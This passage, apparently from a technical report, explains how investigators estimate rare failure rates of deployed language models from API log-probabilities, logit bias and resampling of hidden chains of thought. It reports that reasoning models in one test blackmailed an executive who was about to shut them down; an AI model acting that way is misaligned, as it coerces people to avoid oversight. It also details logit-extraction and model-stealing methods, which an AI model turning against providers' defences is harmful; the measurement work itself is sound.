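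Their largest gains came from rare phrases, which resemble failures such as a forbidden keyword or an unsafe command. They took 7,647 phrases of one to six words and estimated how often GPT-2, a small model from 2019, writes each of them. Instead of counting how often a phrase appeared, they computed the probability that it would come next at every position in 4,000 sampled texts, then averaged the results. For the 3,700 phrases with reliable enough variance estimates, the median variance was 1.24 percent of counting's for the same amount of compute, or about 80 times lower. None of the phrases of seven or more tokens appeared in the 4 million samples used for counting, but averaging gave an estimate for all of them.

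Outsiders are unlikely to get the same results from a top-k list. Re and colleagues had all next-token probabilities, and they ran each phrase through the model after every sampled prefix, which requires many calls and the ability to supply prefixes. Their phrases were also fixed strings, whereas the last token seldom determines a property of the whole text. When Re and colleagues estimated how often a detector would recognise a hidden statistical mark in a model's text, averaging over the final token alone removed less than 3 percent of the variance in the median case. Conditional averaging is worth trying when the failure depends on an identifiable word, such as a verdict, a tool name or the first word of a refusal.

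### When the reported probability isn't the deployed one

All of these calculations assume that the deployed system drew its tokens from the reported probabilities. But an API may compute log-probabilities before it applies the temperature, in which case a reported −9.21 for "Approved" means a 1 in 10,000 chance only at temperature 1.

The effect also appears in sampled replies. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Wadhwa and colleagues' bounds hold only for temperature 1.

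If the API accepts a custom temperature, the investigator can test whether it affects the reported log-probabilities by sending the same request at two temperatures. If the two lists are identical, the reported values ignore temperature. If the temperature is fixed, the investigator can instead sample a few hundred first tokens and compare their frequencies with the reported probabilities. This requires an input for which two or more tokens are reasonably common. The refund question would not work, because it would return "Declined" every time.

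Given probabilities P(v) at temperature 1, the value at temperature T is

P_T(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(u)^(1/T), summed over all tokens u

The sum includes tokens that aren't on the list. Leaving them out hardly matters at temperatures below 1, because raising small probabilities to a higher power makes them negligible, but it can matter a lot at temperatures above 1. At T = 2 the formula uses square roots. If a total probability of 0.00005 is spread evenly over 100,000 missing tokens, their square roots add up to 2.2, which is more than the square root of the probability of "Declined". Leaving them out could then make the corrected probability too high by a factor of about three.

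Top-p truncation is simpler to check. A token survives only if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than top_p, and the list usually shows whether they do. In the refund example, "Approved" fails this test at a top_p of 0.98. Truncation also raises the probabilities of the surviving tokens, because the software rescales them to add up to 1. At 0.98 the increase is at most 2 percent per token, but over a 100-token text it can compound to a factor of 7.5.

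The incident is evidence about these settings. If the transcript opens with "Approved" and the reconstructed settings make that impossible, the reconstruction is wrong. The shop may have used another temperature or top_p, the input may be incomplete, or the provider may have changed the model.

The same request can also return different log-probabilities each time it is sent. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) saw this in OpenAI's API and suggested that the cause might be copies of the model running on different hardware. Wadhwa and colleagues noticed small differences between runs even on models they served themselves. An investigator should repeat the call and report the spread, which may also help reveal a later change of model.

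If the provider sends each request to one of several slightly different copies at random, the failure probability is the average of the copies' probabilities, not of their log-probabilities. The two methods give similar results when the log-probabilities are close together. But if half the calls return −8 and half return −12, the average probability is about 1 in 5,800, while the average log-probability of −10 corresponds to 1 in 22,000.

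Small errors also build up over a long text. An error of 0.01 in each token's log-probability is harmless for a single verdict, but if the errors all have the same sign, the estimated probability of a 200-token text will be off by a factor of about seven. Tree bounds are no longer guaranteed either, because the proof requires one fixed set of probabilities, and an investigator who builds the tree from hundreds of calls may be combining several.

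## Recovering hidden probabilities with logit bias

If a token is missing from the top-k list, an investigator can use logit bias to push it onto the list and then calculate its original probability exactly, because adding a number to a logit changes the token's probability in a known way. Researchers published most methods for doing this in 2023 and 2024. The methods are useful where an API still allows logit bias, or where a provider agrees to switch it on for an investigation.

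### One failing token

Let z be the logit of the failing token, and let S be the sum of exp(z(u)) over all other tokens u. The token's probability is p = e^z / (e^z + S), so its odds are p/(1 − p) = e^z / S. A bias B raises the logit to z + B and leaves S unchanged. If p′ is the probability with the bias, then

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(z+B) / S = e^B × p/(1 − p)

The bias multiplies the odds by e^B, so the investigator divides the observed odds by e^B to get the true odds. Solving for p gives

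p = p′ / [p′ + e^B × (1 − p′)]

Suppose the bias B is 10 and the API reports a probability of 0.5. The observed odds are 1. Dividing them by e^10, which is about 22,026, gives true odds of 1 to 22,026, or a true probability of about 0.000045. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024), which describes the attack on OpenAI's models, derives an equivalent formula for an API that reports only the most likely token.

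The formula also works for several failing tokens at once. If the investigator adds the same bias to "Approved", "approved" and "APPROVED", p′ is their combined probability with the bias and p is their combined probability without it.

Too large a bias makes the estimate unreliable. In the refund example, a bias of 9.21 raises the probability of "Approved" to about 0.5, and an error of 0.01 in the reported log-probability changes the estimate by 2 percent. A bias of 20 raises the probability to 0.99998, with a log-probability of about −0.00002. An error of 0.00001 could then nearly double the estimate or cut it by a third. At a bias of 100, the API would report a log-probability of zero whatever the true probability. The investigator should therefore aim for an observed probability near one half, which may take a trial call or two.

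### Comparing with a reference token

Carlini and colleagues avoid this problem by reading two log-probabilities from the same call. One belongs to the biased token i and the other to a reference token R, normally the model's top choice, which gets no bias. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels:

p_i / p_R = (p′_i / p′_R) / e^B

With a bias of 20 in the refund example, the API would report log-probabilities of about 0 for "Approved" and −10.79 for "Declined". The difference is 10.79, and subtracting the bias gives −9.21, the log of the ratio between their unbiased probabilities. An error of 0.01 in either reported value changes the ratio by only about 1 percent, however large the bias, as long as "Declined" stays on the list. One more call without any bias gives p_R, and multiplying the ratio by p_R gives the probability of "Approved".

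A top-5 list has room for the reference token and four biased ones, so each call measures four tokens. Recovering the full distribution for one position over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 calls. Carlini and colleagues used the method on five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission, to work out the size of each model's final layer. OpenAI confirmed all five sizes, which is good evidence that the method worked on a live service.

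Finlayson and colleagues describe a version without a reference token. It biases all k tokens on the list, so it covers a vocabulary of v tokens in v/k calls, or 20,000 in this example. But its calculation uses the tiny probability left for the unbiased tokens, so it has the same weakness as the single-token formula with a large bias. They recommend a stable version that takes v/(k − 1) calls and is essentially the reference-token method.

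They also adapted the method to an API that answers from several slightly different copies of the model. The adapted version leaves the two most likely tokens unbiased. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the gap between those two log-probabilities, so the gap shows which copy answered. With n copies, recovering a full distribution takes about nv/(k − 2) calls, or 133,000 for four copies and a top-5 list. An investigator studying one failing token could use the same gap to measure its probability in each copy separately, then average the results.

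### Reading the effect on the top token

Some APIs might report only the top token's log-probability. The investigator can then measure another token indirectly, because raising one token lowers all the others. If a token with probability p gets a bias B, the denominator of the softmax grows by a factor of 1 + p(e^B − 1). The top token's log-probability falls by the logarithm of that factor. Call the fall Δ:

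p = (e^Δ − 1) / (e^B − 1)

Carlini and colleagues derive this for B = −1, to show that even an API that allows only biases of 0 and −1 would reveal hidden probabilities. That setting is poor for rare failures because, for a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it raises the top token's log-probability by about 0.00006, and small differences between calls could easily hide that. A bias of 9 would lower it by about 0.59, and "Declined" would still be the top token. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, describe a related method that uses the top two log-probabilities and a bias large enough to make the chosen token the most likely.

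### Searching with text alone

Logit bias can reveal probabilities even if the API returns none. Morris and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and look for the smallest bias that makes the model output a different token. That bias equals the gap between the two tokens' logits.

In the refund example, biases of 1, 2, 4 and 8 still produce "Declined", while 16 produces "Approved", so the gap lies between 8 and 16. Seven rounds of testing the midpoint and halving the interval narrow it to a width of 0.0625, which gives the ratio of the two probabilities to within about 6 percent. The search takes 12 calls in total.

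The result is the ratio of the failure's probability to the top token's probability. Here the top token, "Declined", has a probability above 99 percent, so the ratio is nearly equal to the failure's probability. If the top token's probability were only 0.3, the ratio would overstate the failure's probability by a factor of more than three. To correct for this, the investigator can estimate the top token's probability by sampling a few hundred replies at the incident's temperature, without logit bias, and counting how often the token appears.

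Morris and colleagues tried to reconstruct hidden prompts from next-token probabilities. They simulated a text-only API with a local copy of Llama-2 and compared binary search with plain sampling. Binary search gave useful results after fewer queries, because much of the information was in very unlikely tokens that plain sampling almost never produces. Rare failures are hard to sample for the same reason, although they measured the quality of the reconstructed prompts, not the error in each probability.

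Searching a whole vocabulary one token at a time is slow. Finlayson and colleagues estimate 800,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with a maximum bias of 100 and a precision of 0.000001. This estimate appears to use a base-10 logarithm. The base should be 2 because each call halves the search interval, and that gives about 2.7 million calls.

Carlini and colleagues speed up the search by biasing many tokens in the same call (OpenAI's API accepted up to 300 at the time). The winning token's logit plus bias must be at least as large as that of every other token, so one reply gives hundreds of inequalities. A program combines them to narrow the possible range of each logit. The first version set each token's bias using the midpoint of its current range, but tokens with wide ranges then won too often, which made the replies less informative than they could have been. The better version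 chooses the biases so that each token has a roughly equal chance of winning.

Carlini and colleagues compared the recovered logits with the true ones:

| Method | What the API returns | Bits of precision | Calls per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top-5 log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five biased tokens, no reference | Top-5 log-probabilities | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Effect on the top token | Top log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 |
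| Binary search | Text only | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, midpoint biases | Text only | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, equal chances | Text only | 18.0 | 3.7 |

In theory, the second method needs only 0.2 calls per logit, but it used 0.64 because the calculation was unstable and sometimes had to be repeated with a different bias.

If b bits of precision means an error of 2^−b in the logit, as the paper's lower-bound calculation assumes, then 6.1 bits is an error of about 0.015, or 1.5 percent in the odds. At 18 bits the error is about 0.000004. These are averages over many tokens, so the error for one very rare token may be larger, especially with the method that reads the top token. But any of these precisions would be ample for a dispute about orders of magnitude.

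The best text-only method took 3.7 calls per logit, close to the minimum of about 3 that any method would need if the logits are spread evenly over their range. The minimum is about 3 because finding a logit to 18 bits of precision within a range of 100 takes log₂(100) + 18, or about 24.6 bits, and a reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most log₂(300), or about 8.2 bits.

### Savings from the low-rank output layer

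A model computes far more logits than it has independent information to fill them with. Just before the output, it holds a list h of d numbers. The final layer multiplies h by a fixed table of weights W, with one row for each of the v tokens and one column for each of the d numbers:

logits = W × h

In Finlayson and colleagues' example, v is 100,000 and d is 4,096, so all 100,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers. This makes the output layer low-rank. If d were 1, every prompt would produce the same list of logits multiplied by a different number, so measuring one token's logit would reveal all the others. With d = 4,096, an investigator needs to measure about 4,096 logits.

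To use this, an outsider first measures the full distribution for about 4,096 different prompts. When the log-probabilities in each distribution are centred on their average, any later distribution is a weighted combination of these. For a new prompt, the outsider measures the log-probabilities of about 4,096 tokens, solves for the weights, and calculates the remaining 96,000 or so. With a top-5 list, this takes about 800 calls per new prompt instead of 25,000.

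The preparation takes about 100 million calls, since it requires measuring 4,096 full distributions at 25,000 calls each. Finlayson and colleagues estimated a price of only $512 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo because each call was so short. Several people could share the results, but someone working alone saves calls only if they need more than d full distributions. The same structure made the 2024 attack possible, since enough full distributions reveal the final layer up to an unknown linear transformation.

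### A few tokens are usually enough

An investigator rarely needs the full distribution. In the refund case, three spellings of "Approved" and the reference token "Declined" fit on one top-5 list, so the investigator needs only two calls, one with the bias and one without.

Other studies that use log-probabilities also tend to need only a few tokens. *RBCorr* (2026), which corrects models' preference for particular answers, uses only the probabilities of the answer tokens and adds those of "Yes" with and without a leading space. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) needs the probabilities of the six digits that models use to rate moral statements. If a digit is missing from the top-20 list, the study gives it the smallest listed value, which may greatly overstate the probability of a rare rating. On an API where bias affects the reported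 log-probabilities, adding the same bias to all six digits would bring them onto the list without changing the ratios between their probabilities.

The small number of tokens also matters to a provider deciding what to allow, because a few failing tokens for one incident would be of little use for copying a model's final layer or reconstructing hidden prompts. Carlini and colleagues needed at least d logits for each of more than d prompts to copy the final layer. Morris and colleagues needed almost the whole distribution to reconstruct hidden prompts. The 1,000 most likely tokens held 98 percent of the probability on average, but using only those tokens reduced performance by 45 percent.

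Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. They saw practical problems with imposing a limit on the general public, because a provider would have to track everyone's queries and an attacker could open many accounts. These objections are weaker for a small group of investigators the provider has already identified.

### Counting biased samples

Binary search needs a temperature of 0, which some APIs don't allow. An investigator who can set a bias but sees only sampled text can instead count how often replies begin with a given token. Suppose "Approved" has a true probability of 0.000045 and gets a bias of 10. About half of the replies will then begin with "Approved". The investigator can limit each reply to one token, since only the first token is counted.

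With n samples, the standard error of p′ is √(p′(1 − p′)/n). A small error in p′ changes the odds by that error divided by p′(1 − p′), in relative terms. The relative error of the estimated odds is therefore

ε = 1/√(n × p′(1 − p′)), hence n = 1/(ε² × p′(1 − p′))

At p′ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, n is 400. Plain sampling needs about 1/(pε²), which is 100 × 22,026, or about 2.2 million samples, about 5,500 times as many. These figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment, and assume independent samples and an API that adds the bias exactly as described.

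The bias doesn't need to be perfect:

| Observed rate | Distance from the ideal bias | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2.2 | about 1,100 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4.6 | about 10,100 |

An investigator who has no idea of the true probability can try biases of 5, 10 and 15 with 20 samples each. In this example, "Approved" would appear almost never at 5, about half the time at 10, and nearly always at 15.

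Investigators can test these assumptions by repeating the measurement at a second bias. "Approved" should begin 12 percent of replies with a bias of 8 and 88 percent with a bias of 12, and both results should give an original probability of 0.000045. If they don't, the API may apply the bias differently, for example by adding it before dividing by the temperature. The odds are then multiplied by e^(B/T) instead of e^B. At T = 0.5 and B = 10, using the wrong factor makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about 22,000. The error would be detectable because, at the same temperature, the estimates from biases of 8 and 12 would differ by a factor of about 55.

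A successful test doesn't prove that the deployed system could fail. If the system discards unlikely tokens with a top_p of 0.98, "Approved" never appears without the bias. The bias makes the token likely enough to be kept, and the calculation then returns a small positive probability for an output the deployed system can't produce.

### What a bias does to a whole reply

The API applies the same bias at every position of the reply. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), which uses a fixed bias to adapt models to new tasks, notes that the bias's effect on a token's probability depends on the text written so far. Dividing by e^B therefore corrects the probability at a single position but not the probability of a whole reply.

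Let b(u) be the bias on token u. The probability of a complete reply y with the biases is

P_b(y | x) = P(y | x) × Π e^(b(yₜ)) / Nₜ, multiplied over all positions t

where Nₜ = Σ P(u | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × e^(b(u)), summed over all tokens u. Each Nₜ depends on the true probabilities of the biased tokens at that position, which are what the API hides. With the weights, an investigator could compute them all and reweight whole replies, which is a form of importance sampling.

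The distortion can be large. Suppose a 50-token reply opens with "Approved" and never repeats the word, and "Approved" has a true probability of 0.000045 at every position. With a bias of 10, every Nₜ is about 2, and the probability of "Approved" rises to about one half at every position, so in practice the model would keep writing it. The opening multiplies the probability of the reply by 22,026, but the 50 positions together divide it by 2^50, or about 10^15. The full reply therefore becomes about 50 billion times less likely, even though its first word is now common.

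Carlini and colleagues used this repetition to measure many positions in a single call. They gave one token a bias so large that the model wrote it again and again, and gave four others a smaller bias, just enough to bring them onto the list. Each repetition produced a new list for a slightly longer text. Such replies are useful for extracting logits, but they don't show what the deployed system would normally write.

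If a failure depends on what follows the first word, the investigator should measure the first word's probability with the bias and sample the rest without it. This requires an API that continues a supplied prefix. If "Approved" has a probability of 0.000045 and 80 percent of the unbiased continuations complete the refund, the failure probability is their product, 0.000036.

Logit bias is poorly suited to measuring failures that can take many forms. Dangerous instructions can begin with almost any word, and no short list of tokens distinguishes them from a harmless answer. Biasing the token "Sure" can reveal how often replies begin with it, but that frequency includes helpful answers to a safer version of the question and omits harmful answers that begin differently.

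### What the 2024 changes closed

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top log-probabilities. This blocked every method that adds a bias and then reads a changed log-probability, including the one-call formula and the reference-token method. Methods that read only the text still worked. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about a tenth as much when the attacker can combine logit bias with log-probabilities, so the change made copying the final layer more expensive but not impossible.

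The change hindered investigators much less. Measuring the probability of one failing token had taken one or two calls. After the change, it took about 12 calls at temperature 0, or about 400 one-token samples at temperature 1. Both are still far fewer than 2.2 million plain samples.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that OpenAI was relying on text-only methods being inefficient. The shortcut through the low-rank layer would make these methods much cheaper once someone had done the preparation. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that removing logit bias would be an effective defense, since they knew of no way to recover full distributions without it. Carlini and colleagues were less certain, and suggested that adjustable temperature and top-k settings might also reveal logits.

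Text-only recovery still works on current open-source serving software. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) tested three widely used programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, on servers they controlled, sending biases and reading only the resulting tokens. Earlier methods recover the differences between logits, but Chen and Gong also recovered their actual values. This is possible because computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the bias at which one token overtakes another depends slightly on the size of the logits. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, their method recovered the exact values of a pair of logits for all 128 inputs on each program, using an average of about 118 calls per input.

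This extra information doesn't improve the estimate of a failure probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. But the experiments support the older methods. Nearly 20,000 responses in one test and more than 45,000 in another matched the arithmetic Chen and Gong expected, so these programs add biases as the odds formula assumes.

Chen and Gong also checked whether logits stay the same when a server processes several requests together. Using two small models, they varied the batch size from one to eight requests. The top token never changed, and the logits they examined moved by at most five of the smallest steps the number format can represent, which is less than 0.00001 for a logit below 32. Shifts that small can't affect an investigation, but these were small models running at high numerical precision, and a commercial service may vary more.

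One proposed defence is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. This hides the logits' actual values but preserves the differences between them, so a provider could adopt it without making failure probabilities harder to measure.

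## Reasoning models with hidden chains of thought

A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, its chain of thought, before it answers. The refund assistant might work out how many days have passed since the purchase, check the policy, and then write "Approved" or "Declined". The chain differs from run to run and may determine the verdict before the model writes it.

The failure probability is therefore an average over all the chains the model could have written:

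p(x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(F | x, z), summed over all chains z

Here z is one complete chain, P(z | x) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(F | x, z) is the probability that the answer following it fails. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) use the same sum for the probability of any given answer and point out that one completion shows only one chain.

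If an API returned log-probabilities for the visible answer, they would give only the second factor, g(z), and only for the chain z that led to that answer. A log-probability of −4.6 for "Approved" means that approval had a 1 percent chance after this chain. It doesn't show how common such chains are or how likely approval is after other chains.

### Two systems that fail 1 percent of the time

Suppose two versions of the refund assistant both approve late refunds in 1 percent of runs. In the first, every chain of thought leaves a 1 percent chance that the model writes "Approved", so a single log-probability reading is enough to recover the failure probability of 0.01.

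In the other, the risk is concentrated. One chain in 100 gets the purchase date wrong and always leads to approval, while after the other 99 the chance of approval is one in a million. The total is again 1 percent:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

In this example, the true failure probability is 0.01, but 99 readings in 100 give one in a million, which is 10,000 times too low, and the other gives 1, which is 100 times too high. An investigator who takes ten readings has about a 90 percent chance of getting one in a million every time.

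Conditional averaging still works here, but its gain over counting depends on where the randomness lies:

p(1 − p) = Var(g(z)) + E[g(z)(1 − g(z))]

The left side is the variance of counting failures. On the right, the first term comes from which chain the model writes, and the second from the randomness that remains when it writes the answer. Conditional averaging removes only the second term, which is all of the variance when risk is even across chains but only about 0.000001 out of 0.0099, or a hundredth of a percent, when risk is concentrated.

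| How the 1 percent risk is spread | Readings for 10% relative error | Runs needed if counting |
|---|---|---|
| Every chain leaves a 1% chance | 1 | 9,900 |
| 1 chain in 10 leaves a 10% chance, the rest none | 900 | 9,900 |
| 1 chain in 100 leads to certain failure, the rest almost never fail | about 9,900 | 9,900 |

If the risk of failure is spread evenly across chains of thought, one reading is enough to measure it, but an investigator can't tell from one reading whether the risk is evenly spread. Even after 300 identical readings of 0.01, almost 1 percent of chains could still lead to certain failure, which would nearly double the total failure probability.

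The log-probabilities recorded during the incident are misleading in the opposite direction. When risk is concentrated, nearly every failing run comes from a chain that made failure certain, so a shop that had saved the log-probability of "Approved" would find that it corresponds to a probability close to 1. Fresh runs would nearly always give a probability of one in a million. Each figure would be correct for its own chain but far from the overall failure rate of 1 percent.

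### What resampling studies have found

Most of the evidence suggests that risk is concentrated, although it comes from outcomes much more common than 1 in 100. The main method is resampling, in which researchers cut a recorded text partway through, have the model continue from there many times, and count how the continuations end. This requires the full chain of thought and a model that can continue a supplied prefix, so researchers mostly use open-weight models.

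The early study *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that reasoned in its visible reply, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in a reply, the researchers tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent and sampled 30 continuations. On one question about an actress, confidence in the leading answer was about 40 percent at the first token and about 100 percent at the last. The correct answer lost its lead when the model named the wrong actress in its first reasoning step. The log-probability of the final answer would have shown near-certainty, but not how uncertain the outcome had been earlier. The share of questions with at least one abrupt change like this ranged from 0 percent for tracking coin flips to 63 percent for joining the last letters of names.

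With only 30 continuations, some apparent changes may be noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 continuations per alternative token, using 1.77 billion tokens across 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them a reasoning model. Most of the small fluctuations disappeared as the sample grew, at the rate expected from sampling noise. In the larger samples, the chance of each answer hardly changed for long stretches, then shifted sharply at a few forks.

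Some influences build up gradually over a chain of thought instead of entering at a single fork. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They picked 40 chains that followed the hint without mentioning it, pasted progressively longer openings of each into the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each opening. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole chain. This makes the cause of a failure harder to locate, but the final log-probability is no more informative, because the hint has already influenced the chain by the time the answer begins.

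The same paper gives an example in which the answer varied across runs but was nearly certain by the end of each chain. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, using eight prompts on which it answered yes in 46 percent of runs on average. When a chain included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer was "no" 99 percent of the time. Yet the sentence had almost no causal effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

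Reasoning models often keep writing long after they first reach their final answer. In the five models that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examines, 41 to 52 percent of the reasoning tokens came after that point. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which cutting a chain short and forcing the model to answer often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models.

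Wang, Zhang and Choi (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025) had GPT-4o grade texts and measured how widely it spread its probability over the possible grades. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 after a brief written explanation. They attribute the drop to the model's commitment to one chain of thought. However, they generated only one chain per judgment, so the figures don't show how much the grade would have varied between chains.

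Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared the probability a model assigns to its answer with agreement among ten sampled answers. They scored each measure by how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On visual maths problems, the answer's probability scored 0.432 for a model that answered directly and 0.011 for a version trained to reason, while the score for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.767. A second experiment supports the explanation that the chain already reveals the answer. Masking every mention of the answer in the chain raised the score of the answer's probability from 0.141 to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. These scores concern whether an answer is correct, not how often a system gives it, and a model that is wrong in every run should be assigned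 a failure probability of 1. But the results show that differences between chains contain information that the final log-probability lacks.

It is less certain whether failures at the 1 percent level look the same. Both forking studies tested only alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent, so they would mostly miss a wrong turn that the model takes once in 100 runs. Even with 200 continuations, an estimate of a 1 percent outcome would have a relative error of about 70 percent. The models were also small or old, except for some that Macar and colleagues used.

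How the risk is distributed across chains probably depends more on the kind of failure than on its rarity. If a wrong approval follows from a miscounted date, the risk should be concentrated in the chains that contain the miscount. The risk of a wrong digit in a copied account number may be spread more evenly, since a correct chain doesn't prevent a slip in the final text. For harmful decisions, the best evidence is a test in which Macar and colleagues gave four open-weight reasoning models a chance to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down. They resampled 20 blackmail chains per model, with 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences that formed a plan affected the outcome more than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost no effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also found that planning sentences, and those in which a model handles its own uncertainty, affected outcomes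 more than routine calculation did. If rare harmful actions begin with an unusual plan, the risk is concentrated in the chains that contain one.

### Why nothing else replaces the missing chain

OpenAI offers summaries of the hidden reasoning, but a summary leaves out the exact text that the answer's probability depends on. In the hint experiment, the hint's influence was spread over many sentences. One sign of it was that "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in hinted chains, a difference that a summary would almost certainly lose.

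Pasting the summary into the prompt as a substitute for the hidden chain doesn't work either. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into chains to discourage blackmail, the blackmail rate hardly changed. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail. A model may ignore or quickly overwrite text it would not have written, so a reconstructed chain could give a very different g(z) from the original. Summaries are more useful for sorting runs. If they mention the purchase date, the investigator can check whether failures cluster in runs where the model got it wrong.

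OpenAI also returns the reasoning in encrypted form, which a developer can't read but can send back in later requests. A developer who saved it could resend the recorded history up to a tool call and sample the rest of the run many times. This would estimate the probability of failure from that point on, given the original reasoning before it. The developer couldn't restart from the middle of a chain of thought or compute the chain's probability. OpenAI also removes the reasoning if the request goes to a different model family or a less capable model. The response includes a field that reports such removals, which an investigator should check before trusting a replay.

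Running the model with reasoning switched off measures P(F | x, no chain), which isn't one of the terms in the sum and needn't be close to their average. Switching reasoning off could remove the failure if the assistant's only error is a miscounted date in its reasoning, but it could make the failure common if the reasoning normally catches a hasty approval.

Prompting a model to reason step by step can raise or lower its error rate. Welch and colleagues ran one model with and without such a prompt. With it, the error rate fell from 36.4 to 29.6 percent on visual maths but rose from 20.7 to 23.8 percent on identifying pet breeds, so no standard correction can convert error rates from one kind of run to the other. The difference can be extreme for individual outputs. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, when asked for a random value from a set with reasoning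 off, always chose 42. An estimate from those runs would have put the probability of every other value at zero. The same test wasn't possible on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3.0 Pro, because neither lets users turn reasoning off.

Changing the amount of reasoning may shift the failure probability too. On newer OpenAI models, a developer can change the reasoning effort mid-conversation, but the response still reports the original setting. The model may therefore have used high effort for a reply logged as low effort.

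### Agents add tool results

An agent alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the results of its actions. If h is everything in the run so far, z the next chain, a the action and o the tool's result, the probability of a whole run is

P(run) = Π P(z | h) × P(a | h, z) × P(o | h, z, a), multiplied over all steps

The failure probability is the sum of this product over all runs that end in failure. Log-probabilities on visible actions give only the middle factor. The last factor depends on databases, websites and other people's software, so even someone with the model's weights has to observe or estimate it.

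Suppose the refund assistant looks up the purchase date, and the lookup times out once in 200 runs. After a timeout, it approves the refund 20 percent of the time. Otherwise it approves 1 in 10,000. The overall failure probability is

0.005 × 0.2 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. Replaying the incident with the recorded timeout gives 1 in 5, and replaying it with a normal result gives 1 in 10,000. The investigator needs the timeout rate as well, which is in the shop's records and not in the model.

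Longer runs also have more steps at which a failure can start. If each of ten steps has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a chain that leads to failure, the whole run fails about 1 percent of the time. The log-probability of the last action depends on what happened in the first nine steps. It is unclear how far the resampling results apply to such runs, because none of these studies followed an agent through a series of real tool calls. The blackmail test, for example, put all the emails into a single prompt.

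An investigator can test the effect of the latest tool result by resending a recorded run with that result changed and sampling what follows. But on GPT-6.2 models, changing an earlier result also removes the reasoning that followed it, so the investigator would be changing two things at once.

### What hiding the chain costs

Access to the weights doesn't make the sum over chains computable, because a chain can run to thousands of tokens and no one can list all the possibilities. Even a developer who samples complete runs and reads the exact probability of "Approved" at the end of each needs about 9,900 runs in the concentrated case. The outsider loses a set of shortcuts, which can matter a great deal.

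One is scoring a recorded chain. *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing among several chains, splits the log-probability of a chain and its answer into two parts:

log P(z, y | x) = log P(z | x) + log P(y | x, z)

The total probability of any long chain is tiny, so the individual tokens are more informative. Suppose every chain reaches a point where it states the purchase date, with a 1 percent chance of getting it wrong, and a wrong date always leads to approval. Someone who can see log-probabilities inside the chain reads 0.01 at that point in every run. Measuring the concentrated risk then takes one reading instead of 9,900, the same as measuring the even one. This method fails if the failure builds up gradually, as in the hint experiment, because the risk is not concentrated in any single token.

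An investigator would find the fork by restarting from points partway through the chain. Averaged over questions and models, *Forking Fast* used about 9 million tokens per chain, which would cost about 90 dollars at the launch price of GPT-6.1 Sol, and longer chains would cost more. Restarting less often saves money but can miss the fork. With 30 continuations per alternative token, the average error near forks rose from 0.067 to 0.159 as the gap between restarts grew from 4 to 16 tokens. Bigelow and colleagues also developed a way to smooth the estimates between neighbouring positions. Smoothing improved estimates from small samples, but it did slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest forks, and its 90 percent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 percent of the time in their tests. An investigator should therefore use smoothing to decide where to look, then take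 more samples at the suspected fork before reporting a number.

Restarts from a failing chain explain that chain's failure, but they don't give the overall failure probability, because other chains may make the same mistake by a different route or avoid it. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) shows how unrepresentative one chain can be. On a set of competition maths problems, restarting from several points along a chain and taking the most common answer improved accuracy by up to 13 percent compared with using the chain's own answer.

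The third shortcut is reweighting, the basis of importance sampling. Suppose a developer alters the model so that it gets the date wrong half the time instead of 1 percent of the time, and changes nothing else. Each failing run then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and about 100 runs give the original rate to within 10 percent, whereas counting failures in the original model takes 9,900. A run's weight is the probability of its chain under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An outsider may be able to make failures more common by rewording the prompt, but can't calculate the weights without the chain and its probabilities.

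## Confidence bounds from samples alone, and what they cost

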